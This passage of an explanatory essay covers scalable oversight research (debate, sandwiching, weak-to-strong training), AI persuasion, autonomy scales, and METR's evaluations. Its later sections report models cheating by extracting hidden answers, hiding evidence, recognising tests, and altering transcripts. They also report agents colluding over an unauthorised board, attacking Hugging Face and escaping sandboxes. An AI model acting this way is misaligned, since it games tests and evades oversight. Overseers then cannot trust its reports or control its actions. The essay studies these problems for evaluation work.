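| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

*Accuracy in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.*

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it, so they weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation containing the answer, which they could look up in the text.

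The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for being too good. One of them had scored 84 percent on the examination questions without help. The exclusions were consistent with the design, but they removed the people the model was least likely to help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in a real case. Without those answers, participants would have had to work out for themselves which of their methods were reliable.

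The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. On the examination questions, using the model raised average confidence from 54 to 80 percent. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. About 16 were wrong, when 99 percent confidence implies about one error. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

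Sandwiching in its original form also stops working once a model outperforms the experts, as leading models have on the GPQA Diamond science questions. Researchers can still use an answer key, or choose a weaker judge to maintain a gap in ability between judge and model.

### Consistency checks

Some of the participants' methods required no knowledge of the subject. Before choosing among four options, they asked the model whether each one was true, restarting the conversation each time so that its earlier replies couldn't affect the next one. If the model labels two incompatible options true, a person can tell that at least one of those replies is wrong, even without knowing which.

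The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate session, a 50 percent chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100 percent, not 120, so at least one is off by 10 points or more. A forecast that the bill is more likely to pass by June than by December must also be wrong, because anything that happens by June has happened by December. These checks rely only on logic, so they work on a system of any ability, and even one far better than every human forecaster could fail them.

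Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence, because a system can be consistently wrong. A Go program ought to evaluate a position the same way if someone rotates the board. KataGo would probably have passed that test on the positions where it misjudged the ring of stones, since it would have made the same mistake in every orientation. Bowman and colleagues mention accepting only the medical advice that a model gives consistently, but say this isn't guaranteed to work. Consistency checks can therefore rule out some answers a judge might have believed, but they can't show that the remaining answers are right.

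### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally able AI systems argue before a human judge. Each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge would only have to follow the criticisms, not find them. The proposal works only if a truth is easier to defend than a lie against an able opponent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked questions.

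| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Able to read the story | 89% | 92.5% |

*Judges' accuracy on questions with two possible answers. The 89 percent comes from an earlier study.*

After a debate, the human judges did almost as well as people who had read the story. When the judges were wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

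Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to sixteen versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The extra skill gave more help to the debater with the correct answer, but it also made a lone consultant with the wrong answer better at misleading judges.

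These judges lacked only information. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, and anyone can recognise a genuine quotation. Judges may also lack skill, such as the ability to follow mathematics. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

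Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. This is probably because a dispute about algebra has no equivalent of a verified quotation, so a judge who can't do the algebra can't tell which debater made the mistake. The comparison with unaided judges matters more than the comparison with consultancy, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on.

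Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained the judge models to answer questions, not to assess debates, so better training might help. They also tested the models without further training, whereas the original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts until both sides argued as well as they could. A weak result from untrained debaters therefore neither refutes nor supports that proposal.

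Another of their experiments let the model choose which answer to defend, as models normally do in use. A judge who heard only this model was equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When a second model argued against it, the judge accepted wrong answers much less often but also rejected a few more right ones.

### Weak-to-strong training

Judges can also assess a stronger system in order to train it. If people can't label the answers to hard questions correctly, a model that learns from their labels might learn their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by putting a small language model in the place of the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three steps that they and later researchers follow. They train a small model on correct answers, and its accuracy is the weak performance. They have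 it label new questions, errors included, and train a large model on those labels, which gives the weak-to-strong performance. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6, so the large model has recovered 60 percent of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling. If it had copied all the small model's answers, including the mistakes, it would have scored 60 percent and the PGR would be zero.

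The large model can outperform the small model that supervises it because it already has much of the necessary ability from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random errors in the labels do limited harm because they have no pattern to learn. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the small model calls every long argument valid, the large model may learn to do the same, since that rule fits the labels better than the truth does. Burns and colleagues treat this imitation of the supervisor's mistakes as a central problem to understand, and they add a training term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions. This helps if the large model is right where it disagrees with the small one, but does harm if it is wrong.

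Later theory reaches a similar conclusion. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and attributes them mainly to the teacher's quality and to training the student to match the teacher's labels. The teacher has to do well on new cases, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and training has to stop before the student fits the teacher's errors. In the example above, the student must disagree with its teacher on at least 12 percent of the questions to score 12 points higher. If people were the teachers, the student would often contradict them, and the disagreements alone wouldn't show who was right.

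### What happens as the gap widens

All these experiments used particular pairs of judge and system, so they don't show how quickly oversight deteriorates as the system improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with four games between an overseer, the Guard, and a system trying to defeat it, the Houdini. In the first, the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard has to spot it. In the second, based on the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify the killer among them. The third is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company, and the fourth is debate, with the judge as the Guard.

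The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini, and plotted these against its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected each plot to be flat at low levels of general ability, where a model can't play the game at all, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. The slopes of the rising parts determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve.

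In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, which is encouraging. When the task was to find hidden faults in programs, the ratings of the models hiding them (Houdinis) rose faster than those of the models looking for them (Guards). This was because abler Houdinis more often produced a faulty program that passed its ordinary tests, not because they hid the faults better. When a faulty program did pass, Guards caught it about as often as they did with less able Houdinis.

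One strategy is to bridge a large gap in ability in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the Houdini is 400 points more able, a single check succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two stages of 200 points each, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage at each stage and wins 76 percent of the time, so both stages succeed 58 percent of the time. With four stages of 100 points each, the overall chance drops to 52 percent because there are more chances to fail.

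Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the best that such a chain could do across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in programs | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

A gap of this size means people would prefer the weaker model's answer about once in eleven comparisons. Debate's figure of 51.7 percent, though by far the highest, is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games a random player would almost never win, so the low figures there do reflect some ability.

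These estimates come from simple games, and the researchers had instructed the Houdinis to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive over a long period of training might be better at it. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, so real overseers might do better than the estimates suggest. It is also optimistic to assume that a model becomes trustworthy once it has passed a check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an AI overseer may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit the overseer.

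### A gap that nobody can grade

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. Bowman and colleagues had answer keys, Khan and colleagues had the stories, and calculating a PGR requires the correct labels that give the ceiling. The main objection is that a procedure that works when experts can grade the stronger system's answers may fail when they can't. As *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out, people struggle by definition to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. If a system they trained this way seems to misbehave, they can't easily tell whether it has gone wrong or has seen something they missed.

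Kenton and colleagues' results give this objection some support, since the advantage of debate shrank when judges lacked skill rather than information. The results might differ again if no person could bridge the gap in skill. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may surpass their judges in reasoning, and that it is unclear whether debate would work with models that deceive.

Bowman and colleagues want to repeat the cycle with many tasks and increasingly capable models rather than extrapolate from one experiment. They would continue until people without access to the experts get the right result at the first attempt. If a procedure kept succeeding as the gap between judge and system grew, and failed only in ways that researchers could predict, they could reasonably trust it somewhat beyond the largest gap at which they had graded it. Engineers trust a new bridge on similar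 grounds, but they also have a theory of why bridges stand up, and there is less theory of why a judge could follow a debate between far more able systems.

These experiments can rule out bad procedures, even if they can't show that a procedure is good, because failures are more likely than successes to generalize. A procedure that can't help a weak model judge mathematics that people understand is unlikely to help people judge mathematics that nobody understands.

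Goldman's eclipse example suggests a further test, in which judges assess answers that nobody can grade yet but that somebody will be able to grade later. For example, mathematicians could hear two models debate whether a long proof is valid and record their verdicts before anyone has a formal version to run through a proof checker. The gap would be real when they judged, and their verdicts could still be checked later. This would work only for questions that eventually have a checkable answer, so it would leave out much of law, history and ethics.

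### What a judge's conviction is worth

In most of these procedures, the verdict is whatever the judge finds convincing, which is a problem if AI is more persuasive than people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

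The AI models moved opinion further than any group of people did. They beat random members of the public by 8.2 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

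The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The models wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 a conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

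Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a judge usually has to give a verdict straight away, before the effect has had time to fade.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied people giving opinions on policy, where there is no answer key, rather than overseers asked to look for errors. A trained judge with time to check the claims might resist persuasion better. Even so, the results make it harder to trust a verdict that a judge reached by talking to a single capable system. Goldman's novice would also take a model's immediate reply, with dozens of relevant facts, as a sign of superior knowledge.

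A judge's conviction is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers are more likely to convince the judge than wrong ones. If a system could convince a judge of 90 percent of true answers and 90 percent of false ones, the judge's conviction would carry no information, however strong. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the lone adviser that chose its own answer was nearly as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. By contrast, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 94 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident. Those judges heard both sides, had verified quotations, and read no more than 900 words in all, so neither side could win by sheer volume.

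An examiner can measure how reliable a particular judge's conviction is by having the system argue for wrong answers to questions with known answers, and counting how often it convinces the judge. If it convinces the judge of wrong answers as often as right ones, the examiner should disregard that judge's verdicts on similar questions, including those the judge is sure about.

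## Autonomy and control: who did the work, and who controls the test

A judge who can tell good answers from bad also needs to know how a system produced them. A person may have corrected the system along the way, or the system may have scored points without doing the task. These possibilities matter most for AI agents, which are language models that use a computer to carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out those steps without human direction. Control is the limits people keep on what the agent can do and their power to stop or correct it.

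### Does an intelligent system need goals of its own?

Some researchers count autonomy as part of general intelligence in machines. The autonomy scale in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) ends with agents that act on "intrinsic motivation", such as humans and AGI. According to the paper, most AI at the time could perform complex tasks but had no will to do anything except turn inputs into outputs. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) ranks systems below "ultimate AGI" if creating them still takes human effort. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work.

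One reason for this view is that choosing what to do takes intelligence. A scientist who picks a question worth ten years of work shows judgement that the assistant who runs the experiments may not have. If people always choose an AI's tasks, they may be supplying the judgement that it lacks.

Judgement about goals is different from having goals of one's own. An examiner can ask a system to propose research questions and have experts grade them, so this judgement can be tested like any other ability. Whether the system would have taken up research without being asked is a matter of motivation. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on whose goals a system achieves. A lawyer who takes whatever cases her firm assigns isn't less intelligent than one who picks her own, and pursuing goals that nobody gave it doesn't make a mosquito intelligent.

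Working without supervision is poor evidence of intelligence too. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes autonomy a condition of full AGI, but its lowest level, fixed automation, already requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows. The next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. A payroll script can run unsupervised for years because the job doesn't change, so the scale needs other conditions, such as generality, to distinguish the script from an intelligent agent.

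### "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves autonomy out of its definition of AGI. The framework, from Google DeepMind, rates a system by its performance and generality.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
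| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

*The levels of performance in the framework, which also has a level 0 for software that is not AI.*

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. These include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, so a system that cannot learn would not count as general, however well it did its existing tasks.

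Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and a system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it |
| 2. Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when the person calls on it |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals |
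| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously |

Morris and colleagues hold that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should choose. For example, even if cars could drive themselves perfectly, a learner would still have to take a driving test in a car without self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

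The separation is less clean than the two tables suggest. Morris and colleagues say that the top three levels of autonomy may work well only if a system can recognize when to ask for help and understand the people it works with. It therefore helps to distinguish how much a system could do unaided, which is an ability testers can try to measure, from how much people let it do, which is a choice about deployment.

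*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection to the framework, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They think generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it in place of "narrow" and "general". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of the framework's treatment of autonomy, but points out that an AI laboratory wrote the framework and remains involved in choosing benchmarks and making any revisions. This gives the company a say in how others rate its products.

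Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy comes at the expense of control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people give up. Morris and colleagues side with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who holds that people can keep a high degree of control over a highly automated system. He is right about simple machines such as lifts, which run all day without an operator and stop when someone presses the emergency button. Such a button is less useful for an agent that takes thousands of steps nobody reads, because people may not know when to press it.

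### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR first has skilled people do each task, and records how long they take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and has roughly the form

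*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, whatever the value of *b*.

A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five could give it only tasks of up to two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes.

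The scale has no built-in maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits it in practice. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50 percent of the time.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

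| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, the results range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is almost no guide to how capable the model is.

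The differences come from how the tester scores cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent (three out of five) if the tester discards the runs with cheating. The task is beyond the model's horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two.

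Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which is what a customer wants to know. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means, but a model that finds the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program. Millière and Rathkopf's student who cheats likewise gets a real mark without showing competence. Discarding the runs would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

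METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusions are reasonable, but evaluators who rely on the trend could miss a model that departs from it, and detecting such a model is one of the main reasons for testing.

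### Work that is harder to check

METR also has to use tasks that a program can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November and reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

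The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published equally detailed figures. His criticism applies more to forecasts based on the chart than to METR's measurements, which describe well-defined tasks with checkable results.

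### Dividing the credit

Company figures about real work are also hard to interpret because people usually help the AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If the agents had succeeded at 80 percent of all such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40 percent without help.

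Counting interventions is a crude way to divide credit between an agent and its supervisor. An agent that asks which of two budget figures is current has shown an ability that Morris and colleagues consider essential to generality. If a supervisor has to replace the agent's whole method, most of the credit belongs to the supervisor. An intervention may also have been unnecessary because the agent would have corrected the mistake itself. A tester would have to rerun the task without an intervention to find out how much it contributed.

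Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads." In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The measure is also a poor guide to importance, since a system could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the most important decisions.

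METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead, using eleven weeks of access to internal data to compare how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. If it is right, the pace on Anthropic's index would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI.

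In informal polls, staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold and doesn't affect the other half, such as waiting for a model to train. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, making it only 1.85 times as fast, so both figures could be right.

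In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already objected to a survey of this kind for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a further problem with companies' self-reporting. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

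At Anthropic, the AI mostly assisted human researchers. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers remained in control of the process, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

A more direct test is to see what agents produce without people. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be especially critical of work on their own questions. Still, the outcome agrees with METR's finding about AI-designed tests, and it shows that an agent can be highly autonomous without the judgement to use that autonomy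 well.

### Restrictions that hide ability

A developer can also make a system look less capable by limiting what it may do. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks in eleven fields. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with only 12 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6. Safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Without the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra came first. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which the benchmark's makers attribute to its looser filters.

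The filtered score reflects what customers will get, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do. A filter can be removed, and someone who steals a model or tricks it into answering may get its full ability. For its June evaluation, METR therefore received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one without the usual guardrails. Tools make a similar difference, as ARC Prize found when it changed the harness around Astra, so a score without tools may be a poor measure of a system that has them.

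Loosening the limits so that a system can show what it can do may also let it do harm. To test whether an agent can break into computers, for example, a tester has to let it try. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests, reached the open internet and entered the real systems of outside organisations.

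### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents escaping the conditions of a test happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running a benchmark of hacking ability and had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

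The trouble began because some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, so no agent could pass them honestly. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. The agents cooperated to find a general way of fooling the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

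The agents also tried to alter the records of their work. METR found altered passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the alterations it saw were small. Examiners use transcripts to tell honest work from cheating, so if agents can change them, measurements that depend on detecting cheating, including the time horizon, become less reliable.

The incident is mixed evidence of ability. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, which a test of isolated agents is not designed to measure. It is hard to say whose ability this was, because one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, while many agents pursued similar ideas in parallel. Some of the success may have come from the number of agents. Much of their effort was also misdirected, because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands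 that OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

The investigators, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They were in effect weaker judges who needed help from the kind of system they were investigating.

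### Systems that recognise a test

A system that recognises it is being tested can spoil the test by behaving differently, even if it doesn't tamper with the scorer. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In June, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and noted that the model had substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

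A model that gets better at recognising tests could seem to behave better when it doesn't. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 percent of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, examiners will see violations in 5 percent of test runs. If the next version recognises 80 percent, they will see violations in 2 percent, even though both versions behave equally badly in real use.

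For this reason METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. A company that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Since bad behaviour is also a concern, it may seem that no evidence could satisfy METR. Its answer is that outsiders can't settle the matter by testing a finished model, and need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out why the behaviour improved.

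Internal monitoring can also fail. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's publications list.

### Why obedience is not a measure of intelligence

Obedience doesn't show whether a machine is intelligent. People sometimes take an obedient machine to be stupid because they think a truly intelligent being would have ideas of its own, while others are impressed when a machine does exactly what they asked. Yet a pocket calculator follows instructions, and so does a surgeon who uses the hospital's checklist. A system may comply because it cannot do anything else, because training made it cooperative, or because it has worked out that someone is watching.

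Disobedience is no better as evidence. A faulty thermostat fails to hold its setting, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored the limits of their task. They differ in how much skill the violation took. Tamindir reports GDPx results in which models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, so rule-breaking could hardly help a tester tell the more capable models from the others.

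Obedience can reveal ability when the instructions are hard to follow. A system that builds a program that meets a fifty-page specification has probably understood the specification. But the evidence comes from the difficulty of the task, so a system that understood the specification well enough to exploit its loopholes would have shown comparable ability. A refusal is hard to interpret because the system may give a blank answer either because it doesn't know or because a filter blocked its response.

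Making a system more obedient therefore doesn't make it less intelligent, and people can't infer from a system's good behaviour that it is too weak to be dangerous. They need separate evidence about what it can do and about how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

### Outside evaluators

Most of this evidence belongs to the companies that make the systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. The terms of such assessments have often been restrictive. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public should therefore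 not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not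 seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic went further on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

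The value of such terms depends on how a company uses its right to redact. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research pace, which began before the September pledges and was separate from them, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster and so increase the danger. Even if he is right about the danger, readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion. Like Goldman's novice, they can judge an expert's record and interests but not the evidence itself.

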